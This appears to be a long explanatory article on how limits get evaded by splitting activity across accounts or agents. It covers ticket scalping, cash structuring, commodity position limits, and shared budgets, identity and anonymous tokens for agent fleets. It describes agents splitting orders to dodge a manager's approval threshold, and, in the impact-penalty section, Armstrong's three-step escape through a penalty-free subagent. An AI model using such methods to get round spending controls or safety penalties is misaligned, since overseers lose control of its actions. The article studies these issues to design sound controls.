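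Ticketmaster can earn fees when a broker buys a ticket and again when the broker resells it on Ticketmaster's site. The FTC alleges that the company collected $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024 (Godoy, 2026). The FTC also alleges that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided against having another company verify buyers' identities because this would have been "too effective".

Ticketmaster estimated the cost of stricter enforcement in an internal 2018 slide, which the FTC included in its complaint against Key Investment Group. The slide lists five brokers with a combined 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets. Ticketmaster estimated that removing those tickets from its resale site would cost it up to $959,000 in operating income, and warned of a "serious negative economic impact" if it applied an eight-ticket limit across the board. The broker with the most tickets was Reps & Company,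 apparently the same company that the government sued eight years later.

Ticketmaster contends that Congress passed the BOTS Act to help ticket sellers, not to make them liable. Live Nation also objected that the FTC had not linked any resale listing to the circumvention of a particular control (Music Business Worldwide, *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company’s bid*). On 28 September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the FTC's claims (Atkins, 2026, *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case*). The two sides were still arguing the case in November (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*).

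The FTC's two cases are slightly in tension. The agency argues in its case against the broker that Ticketmaster had real controls and the broker defeated them, but it argues in its case against Ticketmaster that the company knowingly let brokers through. Both claims can be true if Ticketmaster blocked ordinary violators while tolerating large resellers, though each defendant has an interest in blaming the other.

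Anyone relying on a limit therefore has reason to ask what its enforcer earns when people evade it. An AI provider that charges by use could be similarly tempted to allow evasion, since a customer with fifty accounts may look like fifty paying customers. A provider that sells flat subscriptions may instead have a reason to stop it, because accounts that use their whole allowance can cost more to serve than they bring in.

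### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

US banks must report to the Treasury any deposit, withdrawal or other cash transaction of more than $10,000. The Treasury had kept that threshold for about half a century when senators introduced a bill in 2025 to raise it to $30,000. The rule allows larger transactions but, like the purchasing company's $500 rule, makes them visible to someone who might want to look at them.

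A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of one person and that they total more than $10,000 received, or more than $10,000 paid out, in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's US branches are counted together.

Suppose a shop owner deposits $6,000 in the morning and an employee deposits another $5,000 of the shop's money at a different branch in the afternoon. Both deposits are on behalf of the shop, so a bank that knows this must report the combined $11,000. The bank must do so even though nobody has done anything wrong, and regardless of why the deposits were made separately.

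The words "by or on behalf of" refer to two different people, who correspond roughly to an operator and a principal. If a bookkeeper deposits $6,000 for each of two unrelated shops on the same day, the bookkeeper, who made both deposits, has reached the threshold even though neither shop has.

Under guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office, banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even if one individual owns them all. But banks also have to consider how the businesses run. The presumption fails if the businesses don't operate independently, for example because they share employees and premises, or because one repeatedly pays another's bills.

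This adding-up rule leaves gaps. Someone with $19,000 can deposit $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, or use two banks on the same day, and no bank has to file a report. Congress covered these cases with a separate offence, 31 U.S.C. 5324, which prohibits structuring transactions to evade the reporting requirement. It applies to transactions of any size, across any number of banks or days, even if the money is legal. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, and ten in more serious cases.

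The same two deposits are lawful if the depositor had another reason for them. For example, a shop that takes in $9,500 a day and deposits it every evening is not structuring.

### What the defendant has to know

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide what state of mind makes a person guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment that large. It lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for just under $10,000 each.

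Ratzlaf knew about the reports and was trying to avoid them, but he denied knowing that it was illegal to avoid them in this way. The Court held, five to four, that the prosecution had to prove he did know, because the penalty provision then covered only people who broke the law "willfully". Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people may structure cash for reasons that are not especially wicked. For example, a small business owner might make two smaller deposits a week instead of one large one because she fears a report would lead to a tax audit.

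Congress changed the law later that year by giving structuring its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and acted to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. The business owner in Ginsburg's example could therefore be convicted today.

It is hard to tell a depositor's purpose from a list of deposits. A structurer makes a series of deposits just below $10,000, but so does a shop whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash. For years, the US tax agency seized money largely because of such patterns. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money came from legal sources in about nine in ten of the cases it sampled. Those people were not necessarily innocent, since structuring legal money is still an offence, but the pattern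 was a poor way to find the drug dealers and tax evaders whom the reports are meant to expose. In 2019, Congress restricted these seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone had structured to conceal another crime.

### Position limits on commodities

Futures contracts are agreements to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. A trader who holds enough of them close to the delivery date may be able to force up the price that others must pay to close out theirs. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, therefore limits speculative positions. In corn, a trader may hold at most 1,200 contracts, or six million bushels, in the delivery month. Farmers and grain companies that use futures to protect a real business can get exemptions.

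Without an aggregation rule, a trader limited to 1,200 contracts could hold 12,000 by opening ten accounts. The CFTC's rule, 17 CFR 150.4, requires traders to add together their positions in any account in which they own an interest of 10% or more or whose trading they directly or indirectly control, regardless of why they have several accounts. Traders who act together under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as a single trader.

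Suppose a trader has interests in four sets of corn contracts:

| Whose contracts | Number | The trader's connection | Number that counts toward the trader's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader's own | 700 | Full ownership | 700 |
| A fund's | 600 | Owns 40% of the fund | 600 |
| A client's | 300 | Makes the trading decisions, owns nothing | 300 |
| Another company's | 400 | Owns 5%, has no say | 0 |
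| Total | 2,000 | | 1,600 |

The trader is 400 contracts over the limit, although no single account holds more than 700. All of the fund's contracts count, not just 40% of them. The client's 300 contracts count toward both the trader's limit, because the trader controls them, and the client's limit, because the client owns them.

The trader can leave the fund out of the total if the two are genuinely independent. To qualify, they must meet several conditions:

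- Neither knows the other's trading decisions.
- They use separately developed trading systems.
- They have written procedures to keep each from seeing the other's trades.
- They share no employees who control trading decisions.
- Their risk management systems don't pass information about trades to the people who make the other's trading decisions.

The trader must also notify the CFTC. If the fund qualifies, the trader's total falls to 1,000, which is within the limit. A related exemption covers investment firms that have independent managers handle their clients' money.

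The rule also requires a trader who holds or controls positions in several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies to add those positions together, even if each stake is below 10%. This stops someone from taking 9% of each of twelve funds that all make the same trades. The rule was written so that a trader's purpose would not matter, but in 2017 the CFTC's staff said that for the time being it would not enforce this requirement unless a trader willfully used such accounts to evade a limit.

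Enforcing these rules requires knowing who is behind each account. US brokers have to report the owners and controllers of large futures accounts, so the regulator doesn't have to guess from account names or trading patterns. Most AI services have much less information about who is behind their accounts, and proving by technical means that two accounts share a principal is a separate problem.

### Purpose, ownership and control in a fleet of agents

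None of these cases involved AI agents, so applying the tests to them is an analogy and not settled law. The tests agree about the employee who starts forty purchasing agents to avoid asking the manager, but they come apart in less blatant cases:

| Situation | Purpose: did anyone split the work to avoid the limit? | Ownership: is it one party's money? | Control: does one party direct the agents? |
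|---|---|---|---|
| An employee starts 40 agents to buy $20,000 of goods without asking the manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One agent starts 40 sub-agents to finish sooner | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company has 40 warehouses, each with its own agent | No | Yes | Yes, if the company configures them centrally |
| A contractor runs one agent for each of 40 unrelated customers | No | No | Yes |
| Forty unrelated customers each run their own copy of the same agent | No | No | No |

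Dividing work among agents for speed is normal. If one agent starts forty sub-agents so that the warehouses get their supplies by evening, a law like the structuring statute would not apply, because nobody has tried to avoid a limit. The company can still lose $20,000 to a forged invoice, just as it could if an employee had split the order deliberately. A limit meant to bound losses therefore should not depend on the purpose of the split.

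It is also difficult to apply because speed is a plausible reason for almost any division of work, and often the true one. Some evidence would still count against that explanation. Using forty agents to compare prices at forty suppliers saves time, but having forty agents each order $500 of the same boxes from the same supplier does not, so the most likely reason for the split is the $500 limit. An instruction to keep every order below $500 would be even stronger evidence that the limit was the reason.

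An agent may also discover the method without being told to use it. Suppose a company tells an agent to restock quickly, and the agent finds that orders above $500 wait for a manager while smaller ones go straight through. It may start dividing its orders because they go through faster that way. The structuring statute punishes people who act to evade a rule, and here no person had that aim. If the operator notices the pattern in the logs and lets it continue, the case for blaming it becomes much stronger. The resale provision of the BOTS Act similarly covers people who were able to control the conduct or should have known about it.

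Ownership is easier to establish. The company owns the money that all forty agents spend, so their spending goes into one total. The test should be who owns the money or the account, not who owns the software, because operators usually rent the model behind an agent, and its developer may supply the same model to thousands of unrelated customers. An ownership test can also group too many agents together. If the forty warehouses are separate businesses that share an investor, it makes little sense to give them one $500 allowance.

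A test based on control suits agents better in one respect, because an operator by definition can see and configure all the agents it runs. Under the CFTC's conditions for independence, it would be hard to argue that copies of one agent are separate. The copies in effect use the same trading system, and they usually share instructions, tools and records. This differs from the case of two strangers who buy the same software, because under the commodity rule identical strategies matter only when one party holds or controls positions in more than one of the accounts, or when the parties have agreed to act together.

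Grouping agents by who controls them gives the strangest result for the contractor. If all the agents it runs count as one, forty unrelated customers have to share $500 a day, which is $12.50 each. That would be absurd for a limit that protects each customer from a large loss. But if the limit protects a supplier's website from a flood of requests, the supplier needs to know the contractor's total. The cash reporting rule adds up transactions by one person and, separately, transactions on behalf of one person. A service could likewise keep one total for each operator and another for each principal, with a different limit on each.

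Under a rule of this kind, all of an operator's agents count toward one total, so an operator that divides work for speed does not have to justify it and is not accused of evasion. Purpose matters only for punishment, for instance if the operator hides some agents to keep them out of the total.

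## How can one budget cover every agent that an operator runs?

An operator already knows which agents are its own, but it needs a way to count all their usage toward one total and keep that total correct while many agents add to it at once. Operating system designers faced an earlier version of this problem, because a program can evade a per-process limit by starting copies of itself.

### Limits on copied programs

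An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, just as a process is one running copy of a program. On Unix systems, an administrator can limit a process to, say, 60 seconds of processor time. If the process starts a copy of itself, the copy inherits the 60-second limit but its count of time used starts at zero, so ten processes can use 600 seconds in total.

The administrator wanted to limit a job, but the system counted processes. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999) found a similar mismatch in web servers. Operating systems used the process both to keep programs from interfering with each other and to track resource use. But one server process might handle many customers' connections, and one customer's request might involve several processes. Their paper, *Resource Containers*, separated these roles. A resource container covers one activity, such as serving one connection, and the operating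 system counts all the work for that activity against the container, whichever process does it. They built a prototype by modifying the Digital UNIX operating system.

Linux now has a similar facility called control groups. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, and a limit on a group's memory covers every process in the group and in any groups nested inside it. An administrator can also cap the number of processes in a group, which stops a program from copying itself endlessly. These limits hold because only the operating system can create a process, and it records each new process's group. They fail if a program has permission to move itself to a group outside the limit.

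### Passing a budget down a tree

The equivalent for agents is to make every sub-agent draw on its parent's budget. An agent cannot grant its sub-agents more than it has left, and whatever an agent spends counts against its own budget and the budget of every agent above it.

Suppose the purchasing company gives a coordinating agent $1,000. The coordinator spends $100 itself, then starts two sub-agents, giving $500 to one for packing materials and $300 to one for office supplies. The packing agent spends $50 and starts two sub-agents of its own, for the northern and southern warehouses, with $200 each.

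| Agent | Budget | Spent by the agent itself | Granted to sub-agents | Left to spend or grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | $1,000 | $100 | $800 | $100 |
| Packing materials | $500 | $50 | $400 | $50 |
| Office supplies | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| Northern warehouse | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Southern warehouse | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 |

The last column adds up to $850, and the agents have spent $150, which makes $1,000. If the packing agent tried to start a third sub-agent with $100, the system would refuse, because the packing agent has only $50 left.

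The northern agent now buys $120 of boxes. The system records $120 spent of the northern agent's $200, $170 of the $500 for the packing agent and everything below it, and $270 of the $1,000 for the whole tree. The company pays the $120 only once. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, also applies each charge to every ancestor, so a parent's total includes spending several levels below it.

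The tree can't spend more than $1,000 because each branch stays within its own limit. The two warehouse agents can spend at most $200 each. The packing agent's own spending and its grants together can't exceed $500, so its whole branch can't spend more than that. Likewise, the coordinator's own spending and its grants can't exceed $1,000, which limits the whole tree to that amount. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a general proof of this kind, and its software checks the grants before any agent calls a model.

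Starting more agents therefore splits the same budget into smaller shares. If the coordinator had started forty sub-agents before spending anything, they would have had $25 each on average.

Requiring each sub-agent's limit to be lower than its parent's doesn't cap their combined spending. Under a parent with a $1,000 limit, forty sub-agents with $500 each would meet that requirement and could spend $20,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings on delegated work, including its computing cost and how many levels deep it may go, and these ceilings can only fall from one agent to the next. In this framework, infrastructure outside the agents also tracks what they use. That tracking is essential because falling ceilings alone don't stop two sub-agents from both spending the same remaining money in their parent's budget.

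Agents don't always form a tree, either. The northern and southern agents might both ask the same specialist to buy something, and each might pass on a claim to the same $50 from the packing agent. The specialist must not treat the two claims as $100. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles such cases by tracking where each unit of the budget came from and refusing to combine claims that overlap.

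### Grants that add up and agents that overspend

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) tested budgets for groups of agents on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, another analysed it and a third wrote a report. The budgets given to individual agents never added up to more than the group's total budget. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it.

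This happened because the system can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends. It can block the next call, but it can't stop the current one from exceeding the budget. The finding of zero violations therefore applies to how the system divided the budget, not to whether every agent stayed within its share. The proof about the tree has the same weakness, because it starts by assuming that each agent stays within its own budget.

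If a system checks a shared budget only after each call, the possible overspend grows with the number of agents. With forty agents, all forty could have a call in progress when the money runs out. The system can prevent this by setting aside the most a call could cost before making it. This is easy for a purchase with a fixed price, but harder for a call to a model that does hidden reasoning before it answers. According to *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), providers charge for that reasoning, and the usual limit on answer length doesn't cap it.

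### Two agents spending at once

Suppose an operator's agents have $100 left in their shared budget. Two agents check the balance at the same moment, and both read $100. Each then places an $80 order, and together they spend $160.

*Global Coherence* (2026) states that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Making each agent check more carefully doesn't help, because no single agent's records contain the total. The operator must either have a central ledger check the total before each purchase or divide the budget into separate quotas in advance.

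A ledger prevents the double purchase only if it checks the balance and subtracts the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. This is called an atomic reservation. The first agent's request reduces the balance from $100 to $20, so the second agent's request for $80 fails. If the first order costs only $65, the ledger returns the other $15 to the balance.

Khan tested this with three sub-agents that each called a Claude model once, all at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, but the software set aside 31 units to be safe.

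| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed, out of three | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, without atomic reservation | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| One balance, with atomic reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Three equal quotas | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal quotas | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without atomic reservation, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent under the other arrangements. Khan set the model to answer nearly the same way each time, so the 30 trials are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent tests. They show that the fault occurs under these conditions, but not how often it occurs in practice.

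Reserving units for safety reduced the amount of work the agents could do. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 budgeted units, but their reservations totaled 62, so the ledger allowed only one. With equal quotas, each agent had 20 units, too few for a 31-unit reservation.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. In a larger set of 110 cases, which includes requests for missing budget features, 11 involved work spread across sub-agents. A second reader agreed only moderately with how Khan sorted the cases by cause. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget problems, so the collection shows that such failures recur but not how common they are.

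An operator can reserve less money for each call if it accepts some delay. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost, and an adaptive method reserves about twice the cost. Counting tokens precisely before each call brings the reservation close to the true cost, but adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

Updating the balance took less than a millionth of a second in Khan's tests, where the agents and the budget were on one computer. If the ledger is on another computer, each request also takes a network round trip and may have to queue. If the ledger takes 5 milliseconds to record each reservation, the last of forty simultaneous requests waits 200 milliseconds. That delay is minor for an agent that already waits several seconds for a language model, but significant for one making many quick requests.

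### When a supplier's reply gets lost

Atomic reservation can still fail if the ledger returns money too early. Suppose the first agent reserves $80 and places its order, but the supplier's reply gets lost. After a few minutes, the ledger marks the order as failed and puts the $80 back. The second agent spends it. But the supplier did receive the first order, so it ships the goods and charges $80. The agents have again spent $160 from a $100 budget.

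Zhu and Wang point out that a longer wait doesn't solve this. Without a reply, the operator can't tell whether the supplier completed the order or never received it. Their system keeps the $80 reserved until it has proof either that the purchase went through or that it didn't and no longer can. If no proof comes, the system writes the money off. *Agent libOS* likewise charges the maximum when it can't establish what happened. Under either system, the company may lose the use of $80 over an order that never went through.

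A similar conflict arises when agents lose contact with the ledger. If two groups of agents can't reach each other, they can't both safely spend from the same $100. Zhu and Wang prove that every group can keep spending while disconnected only if each already has its own share. If the company gives each group $50 beforehand, both can place small orders, but neither can place the $80 order.

Zhu and Wang's guarantees apply only when every purchase goes through a gateway the operator trusts, the gateway can enforce a maximum price, and nobody tampers with its records. They checked small cases of the design by computer and ran experiments in which they deliberately crashed parts of the system, but they didn't test it in a working business.

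### Sharing a rate limit between distant sites

A central ledger is a poor fit for a service that handles thousands of requests per second in several regions, because every request would have to wait for a distant computer. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes limiters at separate sites that work together to enforce one overall rate for network traffic.

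One of their methods estimates the total demand and has each site drop a random share of the traffic. Torre, Chang and Wang explain this method in *Distributed Rate Limiter*, which describes their own implementation of the design. Suppose the company allows its agents 600 requests per minute in total, and gateways in three regions exchange their counts and estimate that the agents are sending 800. Each gateway would then reject a quarter of its requests at random, so about 600 would get through.

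The gateways don't have to consult each other about each request, but their estimate is always slightly out of date. If demand doubles to 1,600 requests per minute, they keep rejecting only a quarter and let through 1,200 per minute until they next exchange counts. Stanojević and Shorten, in *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, criticised existing methods as rules of thumb whose behaviour was hard to predict, and proposed more predictable ones.

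A brief excess may be harmless when the limit protects a server from overload. Overspending is more serious, because the company may not be able to undo a purchase once the gateways have caught up. For a spending limit, the company could give each region a fixed share of the budget and move unspent money between regions now and then.

### A runaway agent and the shared budget

Under a shared budget, unlike separate limits, one faulty agent can spend what all the others need. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a team's research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. An overall cap would have stopped the loop sooner, but it would also have stopped the other two agents once the money was gone.

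The usual approach is to give each agent a share of the total budget. Ye and Tan suggest dividing the budget equally or according to how hard each agent's task looks, and holding back 10% to 15% for surprises. When an agent finishes, any unused budget returns to a common pool.

Strict allocations can be too small to use. If forty warehouse agents share $500 equally, each gets $12.50, and none can place a larger order. The company could instead let any agent spend up to $100 while holding all forty to a combined $500. The individual ceilings add up to $4,000, but total spending stays within $500 as long as the ledger checks each purchase against both the agent's ceiling and the total. One runaway agent can then spend at most $100, which leaves $400 for the rest. In general, if each agent has a ceiling of *L*, *k* runaway agents leave at least *B − kL* of a budget *B*.

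If five agents spent out of control, perhaps because they all made the same mistake, they would still use up the $500, but the company couldn't lose more than that.

Limits on individual agents can also make them less useful. In another of Ye and Tan's tests, which used 70 programming problems, agents with a token budget used 90% fewer tokens than agents without one, but solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though a test of this size could easily miss a real loss. The agents with a budget were also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, so the saving can't be attributed to the token budget alone.

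### Copied agents in SAGA

An operator can also tie an allowance to an agent's identity and ensure that copying the agent doesn't create a new identity. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a security architecture that does this for messages between agents. People register themselves and their agents with a central service, the Provider. When one agent wants to contact another, the Provider gives it a one-time key if the other agent's owner allows the contact. The agent exchanges the key for an access token, which works only for that agent and expires after a set time or number of requests.

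If an agent copies itself, the copy can't register, because only people can register agents. The copy can use the original's keys and tokens, but then it acts under the original's identity and has the same permissions. If the original holds a token for ten requests and makes nine copies, all ten agents share those ten requests.

This protection depends on demanding assumptions. An outside identity service must verify that each new user is human, the Provider must enforce the rules honestly, and users must keep their passwords away from their agents. Registering an agent requires the owner's password, so an agent that obtained it might be able to register more agents in the owner's name.

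SAGA does less to stop a person who deliberately registers many agents. One person can own forty agents, each with the unique registration that Syros and colleagues say prevents Sybil attacks. The Provider counts one-time keys separately for each pair of agents. If a rule allows each agent at a partner company 25 keys, forty agents registered there could obtain 1,000, unless the receiving agent ran out first. The Provider already records who owns each agent, so it could count keys by owner instead.

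Syros and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on SAGA, which blocked seven and limited the eighth, in which a malicious agent held a valid token. They assumed that attackers couldn't get past the human check, so the tests don't measure how strong that check is. SAGA added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

### Escaping an impact penalty

Researchers in AI alignment have studied an abstract version of the same problem. To keep an agent from causing large side effects while it pursues its goal, they proposed subtracting a penalty from its reward for its impact on the world. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve a range of other goals. If the agent could score 10 on another goal by doing nothing and 14 after its action, the change adds 4 to the penalty. A drop to 6 would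 also add 4.

Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could escape this penalty by building another agent, as he set out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). His "subagent" is any agent that another agent builds, whether or not it is a copy. The escape works in three steps:

1. The original agent builds a powerful subagent that pursues the original's goal but has no penalty of its own.
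2. The subagent keeps the original's ability to achieve other goals at the level it would have had if it had done nothing.
3. The original does nothing from then on, while the subagent pursues the goal without restriction.

Suppose the original could have achieved 10 on each of the other goals. The subagent becomes able to achieve 1,000 but makes sure the original can still achieve exactly 10. The penalty compares 10 with 10, so it is zero. Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* argues that a subagent with enough power has many ways to arrange this.

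One reply is that building the subagent would trigger the penalty, because even a half-built subagent could change what the original agent can do. Armstrong answered that nobody had proved it impossible to avoid the penalty at every step, so a highly intelligent agent could probably do so in most situations. This argument is a reason not to rely on the penalty, but it doesn't show that any particular agent could escape it.

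Another reply is to measure changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's own abilities. Armstrong had earlier proposed asking billions of factual questions about the world and comparing the answers with what they would have been otherwise. An agent could still build a subagent under this measure, but doing so wouldn't cancel the penalty, because the subagent's actions would change the answers. But somebody has to choose the questions and estimate what the answers would have been.

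A more limited reply comes from research on agents that let people switch them off. An exact copy of such an agent would let people switch it off too, and building a capable agent with different dispositions is hard. But exact copies don't solve the problem for impact, because if each copy is penalized only for its own impact, forty copies can each have a small impact that adds up to a large one.

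These arguments are theoretical, and a budget has an advantage over the penalties they describe. When a ledger also charges each agent's spending to all of its ancestors, an agent that does nothing while its sub-agent spends still uses up its own allowance. The ledger can do this because it records each purchase and who started the agent that made it. Nobody has a comparable record of everything an agent's actions change in the world.

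### Spending outside the operator's ledger

A shared budget covers only the spending that passes through the operator's system. A sub-agent that has a company card number, or finds a supplier's password in an email, can buy things without reducing the coordinator's $1,000. Provider limits have a similar gap. Khan notes that a spending cap on Amazon's Bedrock service can't cover what the same agents spend with other providers.

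An operator that wants one total can close much of this gap by keeping all passwords and payment details out of the agents' reach and making every purchase through its own gateway, whichever provider receives the money. If some providers charge in dollars and others deduct prepaid credits, the operator also needs a fixed rule for converting between them. In Zhu and Wang's design, one kind of resource can't replace another unless the operator has separately authorised the exchange.

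None of this stops someone who wants to get around the limit. The employee who doesn't want to wait for a manager can open an account with another provider, pay with a personal card and run more agents there. The company's ledger would still be correct for the agents it lists, but it wouldn't include the new ones. The supplier would receive orders from both groups, and nothing in the ledger would help it recognise them as one customer.

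## Can a service limit the principal behind the agents?

A supplier that receives orders from forty agents may want to give each customer one allowance, so it needs to know how many customers those agents represent. It did not start the agents and cannot see who configured them. As Douceur argued, it cannot find out by testing unfamiliar agents, so it needs evidence from an outside authority. It can ask who is responsible for each agent and add up the orders under each name, or it can ask for cryptographic evidence that the agent's user still has an allowance left, without learning who the user is.

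### Putting a name to an agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe identity binding, in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or the agent's actions. Licence plates work similarly, because a registry connects each plate to a person. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

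Services can already ask for several kinds of evidence, but each leaves something open:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a confirmed phone number or payment card | Someone controlled that number or card when the account opened | How many other numbers or cards the same person has |
| A business registration | A legal entity exists that the service can bill or sue | Whether the same owners have other companies |
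| A signature from the platform that runs the agent | Which platform sent the request | Which of the platform's users is behind it |
| An identifier for the agent instance | Which instance acted | Who is responsible, unless the issuer checked |
| A link from a sub-agent to the agent that started it | That the two belong together | Whether the same user started other agents separately |

A platform's signature is a poor basis for a limit, because if the supplier gives each AI platform one allowance, a single user can exhaust it for everyone else there. The name of the underlying model is even less useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical investigator who finds a break-in by an agent calling itself a version of Claude. The agent may have been working for any of Claude's users, so its name doesn't show that Anthropic ordered the break-in. The paper compares tracing an agent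 back to its human principal with the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each agent instance. The ID would contain a unique string and could also include other information, such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that started the instance or were started by it. A service could then trace forty sub-agents to one original agent, even if they ran on different companies' platforms. An ordinary login token can't do this, because it works for only one service and doesn't connect a sub-agent to its parent.

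The supplier can rely on an ID only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures help prevent forgery, but they can't correct information the issuer got wrong.

The links between agents also depend on the user's cooperation. Chan and colleagues note that someone could copy one agent's history into a new one by hand, leaving no recorded connection. A platform could look for similarities between its users' agents, but that would mean inspecting their conversations. The links are therefore most useful for an operator that wants the supplier to recognise its forty agents as one fleet, and much less useful against the employee who quietly starts more agents on another platform.

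*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that expire, cover a defined set of actions, and cannot be transferred by the agent that holds them. The ban on transfer would stop one agent from handing its credential to another, but a person could still lend out an entire agent, or buy goods with one and pass them on. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

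### Nobody issues IDs for every agent

Commercial platforms can give IDs to the agents they run, but people can also run agents on their own computers. The Gradient Institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a platform has no commercial reason to issue IDs to agents it doesn't control. The technical standards are mature, but no issuer is widely trusted.

The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. It helped make these certificates nearly universal. But it only has to check that a website controls an internet address, which is much easier to do automatically than checking who is responsible for an agent.

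An ID is also hard to withdraw if anyone can check it without contacting a central service, because the issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems handle this with short expiry dates, which suit agents that run for an hour better than agents that run for months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that it was too early to know whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. Such systems are further along in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. But those banks already knew their cardholders, while a web forum or a small supplier starts with much less information about its users.

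IDs can also harm people who do nothing wrong. A leaked database of agent IDs could expose what a user has been reading or buying, and whistleblowers may have good reason to stay anonymous. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs in areas where agents can do serious harm, such as large payments. Even there, they would admit agents without IDs but restrict how much those agents can do.

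### Privacy Pass, step by step

A service that only wants to limit use may not need to know a user's name. Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018, first let users of the anonymous Tor browser skip some of the CAPTCHAs they often faced. Apple and others have since used it to check that a person is allowed to use a service, without linking that person's visits to each other.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the protocol could limit agents. Cloudflare runs a network that protects websites from unwanted traffic. In its example, an AI platform acts as the attester and vouches that each user gets only one allowance. Suppose each user may make 100 requests an hour:

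1. The user logs in to the AI platform, which checks that the user has not already received this hour's 100 tokens.
2. For each token, the user's software picks a long random string and disguises, or "blinds", it.
3. An issuer signs the blinded string without being able to read it.
4. The user's software removes the blinding. This leaves a valid signature on the original string, and the string and signature together make up the token.
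5. The agent later sends the token to a website with a request. The website checks the signature and looks up whether it has seen the string before. If the string is new, the website records it and accepts the request.

This is a mathematical version of the sealed envelope with carbon paper that Friedman and Resnick described. Here is an example with small numbers that uses RSA, a common signature method. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

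The agent wants a signature on 5. It picks a random blinding number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The agent divides by 2 to get 14. Since 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, 14 is a valid signature on 5.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the website sees 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they cannot match the two pairs, because almost any other token could have produced the same 7 with a different blinding number. Real keys are more than 600 digits long, and real systems scramble the string before signing it.

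Starting more agents doesn't increase the allowance. If a user with 100 tokens starts 40 agents, the agents share those 100 tokens, and a token can be used only once even if it is copied. To exceed the limit, the user has to get the attester to issue a second allowance.

The tokens have practical drawbacks. An issuer has to sign 1,000 of them for 1,000 requests. A user can't safely use the same token at two websites, because the websites could compare records and see that both visits came from one person. And a website that detects an attack can refuse the current request, but the attacker still has the rest of the tokens.

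### Many uses from one credential

An anonymous credential can replace a large batch of tokens. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (2006), by Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, described an early version that let a person authenticate anonymously up to *n* times in each period. Going over the limit meant using the same token twice, which revealed the person's identity.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) work similarly. The issuer grants one credential, from which the user's software can derive *N* tokens for each website. The software can use the tokens in any order or all at once, and the website cannot link them unless the user exceeds the limit. Forty agents sharing a credential could therefore send forty requests simultaneously. The issuer can't take back the remaining uses once it has granted the credential.

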